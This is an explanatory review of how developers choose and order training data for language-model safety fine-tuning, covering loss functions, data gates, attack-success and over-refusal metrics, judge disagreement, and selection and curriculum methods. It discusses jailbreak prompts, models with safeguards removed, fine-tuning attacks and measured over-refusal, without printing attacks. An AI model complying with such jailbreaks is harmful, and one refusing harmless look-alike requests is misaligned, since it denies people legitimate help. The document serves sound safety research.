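# Choosing and ordering training data for the safety fine-tuning of language models

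## What safety fine-tuning is and where the choice of data enters

Safety fine-tuning is the part of training in which developers teach a language model to decline harmful requests while still helping with legitimate ones. They train it on example requests and responses, such as a request for help with a burglary followed by a refusal, or a question about killing weeds followed by gardening advice. Developers usually have many more examples than they need, and some are much more useful than others. The model may already handle some of them correctly every time, and others may contain answers it shouldn't learn to copy.

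Researchers working on this problem study which examples to draw from the candidate pool (everything that could go into the training set) and in what order to show them. Most methods rank examples by difficulty (how far the model is from responding correctly) or by reward (a numerical score for the quality of a response). Neither measures whether an example would teach harmful behaviour, so some researchers add a gate, a rule that excludes or tones down examples that could.

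### How a pretrained model becomes an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The OpenAI team turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant in three steps that later recipes still follow in outline. The team first trained the model on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. It then had people rank competing outputs for 33,000 prompts and used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would prefer. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the assistant towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Human raters preferred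 a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Learning from demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It keeps the next-token loss of pretraining and applies it to pairs of prompts and responses, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

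Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $|y|$ its length in tokens. $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a token. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the response. The formula does not depend on whether the response is good, so a polite refusal and a set of burglary instructions enter it in the same way.

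Preference training adds a comparison. Each preference pair has one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one; in safety work the chosen response is normally the safe one. The older route fits a reward model $r$ to such comparisons and then looks for the model that earns the most reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after SFT. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The best solution to the penalised problem has a known form, and turning that form around expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

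$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, depends only on the prompt. A standard model of human preference, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

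The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference.

If DPO training starts from the reference model, both ratios equal 1 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response then rises by 2 and that of the rejected response falls by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops to $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47. The pair's weight in the gradient also drops, from 0.5 to 0.38, because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly. DPO therefore has a crude form of example weighting built in. But it doesn't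 protect against wrong labels. If someone has swapped the two responses, training makes the harmful one relatively more likely.

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts and the model writes its own responses, called rollouts. A score then determines which rollouts become more likely. For mathematics, a simple program can check the answer. Where no such check exists, developers use a learned reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, calls this "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), even though it collects no new human labels. For safety, the reward also determines what counts as a good answer. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* says that earlier training had the model either comply fully or refuse. The reward introduced for GPT-5 instead penalises violations of the company's safety policy according to their severity and otherwise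 rewards helpfulness, which can include a refusal with an explanation and safe alternatives.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open family of models trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Safety datasets supply a small part of the data for its Instruct version, with 110,295 of 2,152,112 SFT prompts (5.1%) and 26,671 of 259,922 DPO prompts (10.3%). The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 92.1 on the team's safety tests after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 after reinforcement learning, so later stages can lower a model's safety score as well as raise it.

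### Four decisions about one pool

Data selection involves several choices, and the notation in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate them. At training step $t$, a data policy gives each example $i$ in the pool a probability $q_{t,i}$ of entering the next batch. Deciding which examples to include means setting some of these probabilities to zero and making the rest equal. Weighting allows the nonzero probabilities to differ. Ordering, or a curriculum, determines how the probabilities change from step to step. Xu and colleagues stress that a curriculum need not run from easy to hard.

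An example can get a zero because it would teach too little, or because it would teach the wrong thing, however useful it looks. The second reason concerns whether the example may be used at all, which is a separate matter from how much it would teach. Pretraining has a similar division, and Xu and colleagues list classifiers that flag toxic or private text separately from those that score quality.

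Take an invented pool of five pairs, and a model that already refuses blunt requests for criminal help.

| Pair | Prompt | Response in the pool | Include? | Share of training | When shown | May it be used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | How to "kill" a frozen computer program | Plain instructions | Yes | 30% | First half | Yes |
| B | Blunt request for help with a burglary | Short refusal | No: already learned | 0% | Never | Yes |
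| C | The same request, framed as a film scene | Offer to write the scene without a working method | Yes | 50% | Second half | Yes |
| D | Recipe for lentil soup | A good recipe | Yes | 20% | First half | Yes |
| E | Request for a dangerous mixture, framed as a chemistry lesson | Fluent, complete compliance | Yes, by difficulty | 0% after the gate | Never | No |

Pairs B and E both get no training time, for opposite reasons. B is harmless and redundant. Many selection methods would favour E because it is well written and, if the model currently refuses the request, its response is far from anything the model would produce. A difficulty score computed from the SFT loss could well rank E as the hardest example in the pool, and a method that favours hard examples would then pick it first.

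Deleting E is only one option. A milder gate could mask the dangerous passage, which would remove its tokens from the sum in the SFT loss. In DPO, the same text could be the rejected response, paired with a safe one, and training on the pair would then push the model away from compliance. So whether an example should pass a gate depends on how it will be used, and the text alone may not be enough to decide.

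Real datasets contain many pairs like E. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran an automatic judge over PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used safety preference dataset. The judge labelled 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. The dataset marks which of two responses is safer, and often both are harmful.

### Building safety in, and keeping it

Experiments on safety data fall into two settings, and a result from one may not carry over to the other.

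In one setting, the model lacks safe behaviour and training has to add it. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and used the mix to train models that had no safety tuning. Even a few hundred safety examples made the models noticeably safer. Kumar and colleagues instead start with "abliterated" models, which are released chat models with their safeguards removed. This gives a controlled starting point, but a stripped chat model has had far more training than a raw pretrained one and may relearn refusal more easily.

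In the other setting, the model is already safe, and a developer wants to fine-tune it for another job, such as summarising medical notes, without increasing its harmful answers. Such an increase is called safety degradation. According to earlier work cited by Kumar and colleagues, even modest fine-tuning can cause it, and sometimes benign data is enough. The pool of training data may contain no safety examples at all. A gate's job is harder here because it may have to detect risk in examples that look ordinary. When developers are building safety in, it mostly has to catch visibly wrong responses, like the one in pair E.

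Most experiments in both settings use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. This method freezes the model's original weights and trains small added matrices, cutting the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

### How researchers measure the result

The main measure is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful or adversarial test prompts that draw a harmful answer. A model that refused every prompt would have an ASR of zero, so researchers also report over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that the model declines because they resemble harmful ones. The standard test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) mentions a concern that the test may be getting too easy for the best models. *OR-Bench*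 (2024) has 80,000 prompts for testing over-refusal and 600 toxic ones as a control.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured both quantities on the same models before and after safety training. These are their figures for Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google. ORPO is a preference method related to DPO.

| Training | ASR on StrongREJECT | ASR on WildJailbreak | Over-refusal on XSTest |
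|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) more than halved the attack success rate (ASR) on StrongREJECT, but the resulting model refused over a third of harmless requests. Adding written reasoning seems to avoid this trade-off, though only on this model. The same recipe gave 42.8% over-refusal on Llama-3.1-8B. The two ASR columns also differ, by a factor of almost five for the model with written reasoning. ASR depends on the attacks as well as the model, so figures from different test sets are not comparable.

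Finally, researchers check general ability, commonly with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Safety data can reduce general ability, but it does not always do so. When Ettinger and colleagues added safety examples to a small general training mix, the average over eight benchmarks fell from 29.0 to 27.0. In a similar trial for their reasoning model, an average over nine benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 40.9.

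Having people read thousands of answers is expensive, so nearly all of these numbers come from automatic judges. A judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained to spot harmful text, or a general language model with grading instructions. The wrong judge can badly distort a measurement. Nguyen and colleagues use the classifier LlamaGuard-3 for ASR but match phrases for over-refusal, since a needless refusal is safe text. When they tried LlamaGuard-3 on over-refusal, the SFT version of Gemma had a rate of 0.0%, compared with 36.0% under phrase matching.

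Judges also disagree with one another. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) had seven judges label the same responses and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.232, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language-model judges recognised explicit content such as violence better than unsafe financial advice. Many judges also give only a yes or no, even for answers that are neither, such as the film scene in pair C. *OR-Bench* itself calls refusal "a false binary".

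The audit with the worst results, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), compared automatic judges with human labels on responses to adversarial prompts. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance, and much of the apparent success of some attacks came from judges wrongly flagging harmless responses. The human labellers saw only responses that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so these were difficult cases, and judges presumably do much better on plain refusals. However, competing training methods tend to differ on difficult cases.

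Judge errors can also get into the training data. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to decide which preference pairs were clean enough to train on and to count harmful answers from the trained models. Any kind of harm that this judge misses could pass into the training set and go uncounted in the results.

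## Which safety examples teach the most: number, coverage and difficulty

### How many examples it takes

In 2023 experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, were enough to make models safer, and adding many more soon brought little further benefit. The examples paired hostile prompts with safe replies written by GPT-3.5. Without them, a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, while general benchmark scores hardly changed. But the model trained on 2,000 safety examples was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. The team suspected that the training set had too few harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and later results are consistent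 with that explanation.

The wording of the examples also mattered. The team took questions such as "How do I break into a house?" and rewrote them as instructions to write a guide to the same thing. Models trained on the original questions complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten versions, although both sets covered the same harms. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to their effect without some idea of their form.

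Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, drew on the same collection and varied the number of safety examples in finer steps. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus randomly chosen safety examples. The ASR was about 58% with no safety examples, 51% with 50 and 14% with 250. Doubling the number from 500 to 1,000 only lowered the ASR from 8.7% to 7.1%, while over-refusal kept rising. Somewhere in the hundreds, then, the increase in over-refusal starts to outweigh the safety gained from extra examples.

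*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of a small safety dataset furthest, with 1,000 examples for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The team gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each one, with the relevant safety policy in its prompt. GPT-4o graded every result from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 scored 10 on all three. The team then removed examples from the most common sources and harm categories until 1,000 remained.

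Training five models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on these examples raised their average safety rate (the share of test prompts with a safe response) from 54% to 94%. Their average score on reasoning benchmarks fell by 1.1 percentage points.

It is tempting to read this as proof that 1,000 good examples beat 40,000 ordinary ones, since STAR-1 also beat SafeChain, an older dataset of 40,000 examples, by 20.9 points. However, SafeChain has different prompts and a different style of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate quantity. Two narrower comparisons, each on the same two models, are more informative:

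- Going from a random 1,000 SafeChain examples to all 40,000 raised the average safety rate from 66.6% to 71.0%.
- Replacing STAR-1's high-scoring examples with 1,000 medium-scoring ones lowered it from 91.8% to 80.0%.

On these models, at least, better responses were worth more than a fortyfold increase in data.

The better response depends on the model, though. When Wang and colleagues deleted the chains of thought and kept only the answers, the safety rate of three reasoning models fell by 18.5 points on average. Three ordinary chat models did better without the reasoning, at 96.7% against 93.1% with it, so a fixed dataset can't suit both kinds of model.

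STAR-1 also caused over-refusal. Two models trained on it answered only 68.9% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The team had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the STAR-1 prompts with a similar structure, and added 915 of them to the training data with helpful answers. The share of harmless prompts answered rose to 78.1%, which supports the 2023 suspicion that models over-refuse when their training data lacks harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. However, the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

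### Coverage of harms and responses

A random draw of a few hundred examples may miss whole kinds of harm and include responses that teach little about refusing. Pham and colleagues looked at both problems. They used a classifier to sort their examples into four behaviours: refusing a harmful instruction, answering a harmful instruction safely, refusing a harmless instruction and complying with a harmless one. They then trained on 50 examples of one behaviour at a time. Training on refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm the most.

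Next they compared three ways of choosing examples. The table gives the resulting harmfulness, which a trained model scored from 0 to 4. With no safety examples, the score was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Equal numbers from each harm category | Equal numbers, refusals of harmful instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
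| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

At 100 examples, balancing the categories hardly helped by itself, and nearly all of the gain came from keeping only refusals. At 150, both helped. By 500, the choice of examples hardly mattered, partly because the full collection has only 2,483 examples, so any two large selections overlap. Picking the most typical examples in each category, meaning those closest to the category's average in an embedding space (a numerical representation of meaning), was less reliable. At 350 examples, it did worse than random choice, scoring 0.90 against 0.75.

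Category labels are a crude measure of coverage, since two examples in different categories may teach the same lesson. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, measure coverage inside the model instead, and do so for preference pairs. Let $h(x,y)$ be the model's internal representation of response $y$ to prompt $x$, averaged over the tokens of the response. Each pair then has a difference vector:

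$$z_i = h(x_i, y_w) - h(x_i, y_l)$$

The vector points from the rejected response towards the chosen one. If two pairs have nearly parallel vectors, training on both is mostly repetition. The method reduces each vector to a shorter list of features $\phi_i$. Some describe the main directions in the largest dataset, and others describe directions peculiar to one of the smaller datasets. The length of the list, $q_i = \lVert \phi_i \rVert$, serves as the strength of the pair. For a candidate set $S$, the method builds a matrix $L_S$ with the entries

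$$L_{ij} = q_i\, q_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and looks for the set with the largest $\log\det(L_S)$, apart from a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant is large when the pairs are strong and unlike each other. Take two pairs of strength 1. If their similarity (the exponential term) is 0.9, the determinant is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. If it is 0.1, the determinant is 0.99. Making the two similar pairs 20% stronger raises their determinant only to 0.39, so the dissimilar ones still win. In practice the method adds one pair at a time, choosing the pair that increases the determinant most, with a small bonus for strength.

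The team selected 30,000 pairs (11.6%) from a pool of 259,000, which came from five datasets. ASR here is the average over four sets of attacks, and over-refusal is measured with XSTest.

| Pairs used for DPO | Llama-3.2-3B: ASR | Llama-3.2-3B: over-refusal | Gemma-3-1B: ASR | Gemma-3-1B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 12.8% | 38.5% | 21.8% |
| Random 30,000 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 30.8% | 24.4% |
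| Selected 30,000 | 3.4% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 22.3% |
| All 259,000 | 2.3% | 16.3% | 25.6% | 25.0% |

The selected pairs did far better than random ones without causing more over-refusal, which is unusual in this literature. On the Llama model, the full pool was still slightly better. Diversity again mattered most when few pairs were selected. With 10,000 pairs on the Llama model, a version of the method that ranks pairs by their scores alone had an ASR of 9.2%, against 4.4% for the full method. With 30,000 pairs, the rates were 3.9% and 3.4%.

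The features are built from squared coordinates, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair leaves its squared coordinates along the main directions unchanged. A mislabelled pair can therefore look as valuable as a correct one, and a selection that covers the pool well will also include its mistakes unless another step removes them. In PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the five datasets, Kumar and colleagues' judge had labelled most of the chosen responses unsafe.

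### Learning the ranking from a simulated attack

Rather than decide in advance what makes an example valuable, one can try to learn it. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, prepare a model for a particular threat, in which a customer later fine-tunes it on data that includes harmful examples. They want the safety examples whose effect best survives this. Each example $i$ gets an adjustable score $w_i$, and a softmax function turns the scores into training weights $\gamma_i(w)$ that add up to 1. The scores solve a nested problem:

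$$\min_{w}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(w) - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta^*(w))\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \gamma_i(w)\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

On the right, the model trains on the weighted safety examples, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. On the left, it takes a step of size $\alpha$ towards fitting harmful data, as it would under attack. The validation loss $L_{\text{val}}$ then measures how well the model still does on held-out examples of good behaviour. Solving this exactly would take a great deal of computation, so the algorithm replaces the inner training run with a single gradient step and ignores a second-order term that is slow to compute. It repeats this over small batches, adjusting the scores each time, then keeps the examples with the highest scores.

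Unlike a measure of diversity, this score reflects what a response teaches. An example with a harmful answer should raise the validation loss and therefore rank lower. But this protection is only as broad as the reference data, which consisted of 200 validation examples and 200 harmful ones.

Selecting examples improved safety only modestly. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 examples selected from the 11,604 in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems mixed with between 0% and 30% harmful examples. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 61.6%, compared with 65.1% for a random 5,000 and 62.1% for the whole dataset. The model was still unsafe, answering about three in five harmful requests. Changing the dataset helped much more than selecting within it. With RepNoise-Refusal, the average ASR was 25.9% for all of the data, 25.9% for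 the selected half and 29.5% for a random half.

Safety training took 1.3 hours on the selected half instead of 3.0. But selecting the examples took 3.9 hours, so selection saves time overall only if developers reuse those examples for several models.

### The gap between a refusal and the model's own answer

A well-written example that covers a neglected kind of harm still teaches nothing if the model already behaves correctly. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; a separate project from DOG-DPO) therefore compares each reference refusal with the answer the model would have given.

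They first tested whether a prompt's difficulty matters. They ran a model on harmful prompts from the safety dataset Aegis and sorted the prompts into easy ones, which it already refused, and hard ones, which it answered unsafely. They then gave every prompt the same one-sentence refusal as its training target. Three models had a lower attack success rate after training on the hard prompts than on the easy ones. Because the targets were identical, better-written refusals can't explain the difference. This is probably the cleanest evidence that difficulty matters in itself.

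The full method replaces the two groups with a continuous score. It starts from 100 harmful prompts with refusals and 100 with compliant answers. At each layer $l$ of the network, it averages the internal representations of the refusals into a centre $C_r^l$ and those of the compliant answers into a centre $C_c^l$. For any pair $d$ of a prompt and a response, the refusal score at that layer is

$$s^l(d) = \cos\!\big(h^l(d), C_r^l\big) - \cos\!\big(h^l(d), C_c^l\big)$$

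where $h^l(d)$ is the representation of the pair and $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors align. Averaging over all layers gives an overall refusal score $R(d)$. The value of a safety example is the refusal score of its reference response minus that of the model's own response:

$$\text{SAS}_i = R(x_i, y_i^{\text{safe}}) - R(x_i, y_i^{\text{own}})$$

Examples are ranked by the refusal score of the dataset's reference response minus that of the model's own response. When asked how to deface Mount Rushmore, one model warned that this was illegal but still made harmful suggestions, and it scored −0.100. The reference refusal scored 0.140, so the difference was 0.240, near the top of the ranking. When asked how to slip an insect into someone's food, the model refused outright and scored 0.164, but the dataset's "safe" reference went along with the request and scored −0.108. The difference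 was −0.271, near the bottom. For a prompt about robbing the Louvre, both responses were refusals and the difference was close to zero.

The insect example shows why this method did so well on BeaverTails. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. Without any safety data, the average ASR was 20.2%. Adding random BeaverTails examples raised it to 59.2%. In other words, a random sample of a safety dataset made the model much less safe than leaving the dataset out. With examples selected by DataRx, the ASR was 13.7%. (Another table in the paper gives 17.2% for what seems to be the same run, but the gap to random choice is huge either way.)

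Roughly two thirds of this improvement over random choice was available without scoring the model's own answers. DataRx considers only harmful prompts paired with refusals, so it filters the data before ranking it. The category-balanced method of Pham and colleagues uses a similar filter but does not score the model's answers, and it reached 27.9% in the same experiment. On Aegis, which has cleaner responses, random choice already reached 7.5%, the balanced method 6.0% and DataRx 4.3%.

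An ablation shows that including the model's own response in the ranking lowers the attack success rate (ASR). Selecting 100 examples by the refusal score of the reference alone left Llama with an average ASR of 3.4% on Aegis. Subtracting the score of the model's own response lowered it to 0.7%. For Mistral-7B, the weakest of the three models at the start, the same change on BeaverTails only lowered the ASR from 45.4% to 40.2%.

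A plausible-sounding rule can also be much worse than random selection. Choosing the Aegis examples with the longest responses gave Llama an ASR of 53.7%, seven times the figure for examples chosen at random. The gains in safety generally came with more over-refusal on XSTest, as they had in 2023.

### Difficulty measured from the model's own rollouts

DataRx looks at one response per prompt. But a model may refuse a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around its refusals) nine times and comply the tenth, so a single response is a noisy measure of difficulty. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, sampled many. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, most of them long role-play scenarios, and generated 64 rollouts for each. Three automatic judges labelled every rollout, and the majority decided. The share of harmful rollouts is the harmful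 rate of prompt $p$:

$$\text{hr}(p) = \frac{\text{number of rollouts on } p \text{ that at least two judges label harmful}}{64}$$

A prompt is eligible for training only if $0 < \text{hr}(p) < 1$. At 0, none of the model's rollouts were harmful, so there is no failure to correct. At 1, all of them were harmful, so there is no safe response to train on, because the method takes its training targets from the model's own rollouts.

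Suppose the prompt asks for a film scene in which a burglar explains a method that works. In 24 of 64 rollouts, at least two judges flag usable instructions, so the harmful rate is $24/64 = 0.375$ and the prompt is eligible. The algorithm picks one of the other 40 rollouts at random, perhaps a scene in which the burglar stays vague, and makes it the target for supervised fine-tuning. If only 2 of the 64 rollouts had been harmful, the rate would be 0.03, and the prompt would still be eligible but would rank low.

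Estimates from 64 rollouts are still somewhat noisy. For the film scene, the standard error is about 0.06. A prompt that produces a harmful response 2% of the time has a 27% chance of producing none in 64 rollouts, and the method would then discard it as already solved.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,388 of the 5,000 prompts were eligible. The model never gave a harmful response to 2,607 and always did to just 5. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 2,488 were eligible, 2,504 never failed and 8 always did. Most eligible prompts were fairly easy. On the 8B model, 31% had a harmful rate below 0.05, and only 5% had one of 0.8 or more. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the models after training on half of the eligible pool, which for the 8B model meant 1,194 prompts. They built five training sets:

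- Hard uses the half with the highest harmful rates, which on the 8B model means rates above about 0.09.
- Random uses a random half of the same pool, with the same target for any prompt that also appears in Hard.
- Control uses an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts with the model's own answers.
- Hard-Mixed alternates the Hard prompts with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful answer from the model.
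- Random-Mixed does the same with the Random prompts.

In the table, ASR is measured on WildJailbreak prompts held out from training. The look-alike column shows the refusal rate on harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, and the plain column shows the rate on ordinary harmless prompts. The Control row shows the version of Control matched in length to Hard and Random.

| Training set | 8B: ASR | 8B: refuses look-alikes | 8B: refuses plain | 3B: ASR | 3B: refuses look-alikes | 3B: refuses plain |
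|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training on harmful prompts alone nearly eliminated successful attacks, but it also made both models refuse about four in five or more of the harmless role-play prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and between a third and a half of plain harmless requests. The control condition had nothing like this effect, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. The models seem to have learned to refuse prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, whether or not they are harmful.

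On the 8B model, adding harmless look-alikes reversed 57% of the increase in look-alike refusals for Hard and 86% for Random. On the 3B model, it reversed 31% and 51%. It also raised ASR by 2 to 6 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues call the mixed sets strictly better trade-offs, but this overstates their results, because each mixed set has a higher ASR than its unmixed version as well as fewer refusals. On a second set of attacks, WildGuardMix, the mixed sets barely helped the 8B model, whose ASR was 3.2% before training, 2.9% after Hard-Mixed and 4.4% after Random-Mixed.

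The comparison between Hard and Random tests difficulty as a way of selecting data. Without the harmless prompts, it made little difference, probably because both sets had already pushed ASR close to zero. With them, selecting for difficulty lowered ASR but increased over-refusal. Hard-Mixed had a lower ASR by 2.8 points on the 8B model and 3.4 on the 3B model, but it also refused more look-alikes, which are innocent role-play requests, by 19.0 and 13.8 points. Whether the lower ASR justifies the extra refusals depends on how many attacks a developer expects for each innocent request of this kind.

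The team tentatively suggests that the hardest prompts teach blanket refusal, while a broader sample that includes easier ones teaches finer distinctions, but they did not test this directly. The comparison probably understates the effect of difficulty, since a random half of the pool shares about half of its prompts with the hardest half. Hard was also sorted from hardest to easiest, while Random was shuffled, so order may account for some of the gap. Both models come from the Llama 3 family, and the team chose the halfway cutoff after looking at how the harmful rates were distributed.

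The design does avoid one problem with scores based on the SFT loss, where a harmful response can make an example look difficult, as with pair E in the invented pool. Here the harmful rate describes only the prompt. The algorithm draws the target response from the rollouts that a majority of the judges labelled unharmful, so even a very difficult prompt is not paired with a response they labelled harmful.

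But the same three judges perform both checks, and their mistakes matter most on the hardest prompts. Suppose they miss one harmful rollout in ten and never flag a safe one. On a prompt where 5% of rollouts are harmful, about 0.5% of those that pass would be harmful. On a prompt where 80% are harmful, 8 harmful and 20 safe rollouts out of every 100 would pass, so about 29% of those that pass would be harmful. A method that favours difficult prompts therefore needs a stricter check on its targets than one that samples prompts at random.

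## Ordering from easy to hard

After choosing the training examples, a developer must decide what order to present them in. Most developers use a random order. The main alternative is a curriculum, which usually starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones.

### The curriculum hypothesis

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues gave the idea its modern form in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). They hypothesised that starting with easy examples makes training converge faster and, where the loss has many local minima (parameter settings that no small change improves), tends to lead to a better one. They compared this to solving a smoothed version of a problem first and then gradually restoring the detail.

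Their definition is stricter than "easy first". Let $P(z)$ be the distribution of examples the model should eventually learn from, and let $\lambda$ run from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. Each example has a weight $W_\lambda(z)$ between 0 and 1, and the model trains on

$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

The sequence of distributions $Q_\lambda$ counts as a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls, the variety (entropy) of $Q_\lambda$ keeps growing, and every weight ends at 1. So the model starts on a narrow set, keeps those examples as new ones are added, and finishes on the full set. Many later methods called curricula don't meet this definition because they drop the easy examples once the harder ones are added.

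Bengio and colleagues trained a small network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it spent the first half of training only on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. To check whether the extra images explained the gain, they also trained it on both sets mixed from the start, and it did worse. A curriculum, or easy-to-hard ordering, also helped slightly in a language-modelling experiment, where the average log-rank of the correct next word was 2.78 with a curriculum and 2.83 without. Bengio and colleagues also thought it plausible that some curricula would be useless for some tasks.

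Difficulty depends on the model being trained, so a ranking made for one model may be wrong for another. Bengio and colleagues call an example too easy if it hardly improves the current model and too difficult if no small change to the model would capture it. A blunt request for help with a burglary is easy for most released chat models but hard for one whose safeguards have been removed. The model's size also matters. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranks preference pairs by their validation loss and runs DPO only on the easiest share, in order of difficulty. The best share was 64% of the pairs for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

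### Competence-based sampling

A curriculum also needs a pace for introducing harder examples. In *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019) ranked the training data by difficulty and set the pace with a single function $c(t)$, which they called the model's competence. At step $t$, each batch is a uniform random sample from the easiest fraction $c(t)$ of the data.

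The simplest schedule raises $c(t)$ at a constant rate. But as the eligible set grows, each newly admitted example has a smaller chance of entering a batch, so the model has less time to learn from it. Platanios and colleagues therefore made new examples arrive more slowly as the set grows:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{P}{c(t)}$$

Here $P$ is a constant. Solving this with a starting competence of $c(0) = c_0$ and full competence at step $T$ gives

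$$c(t) = \sqrt{\frac{(1 - c_0^2)\,t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

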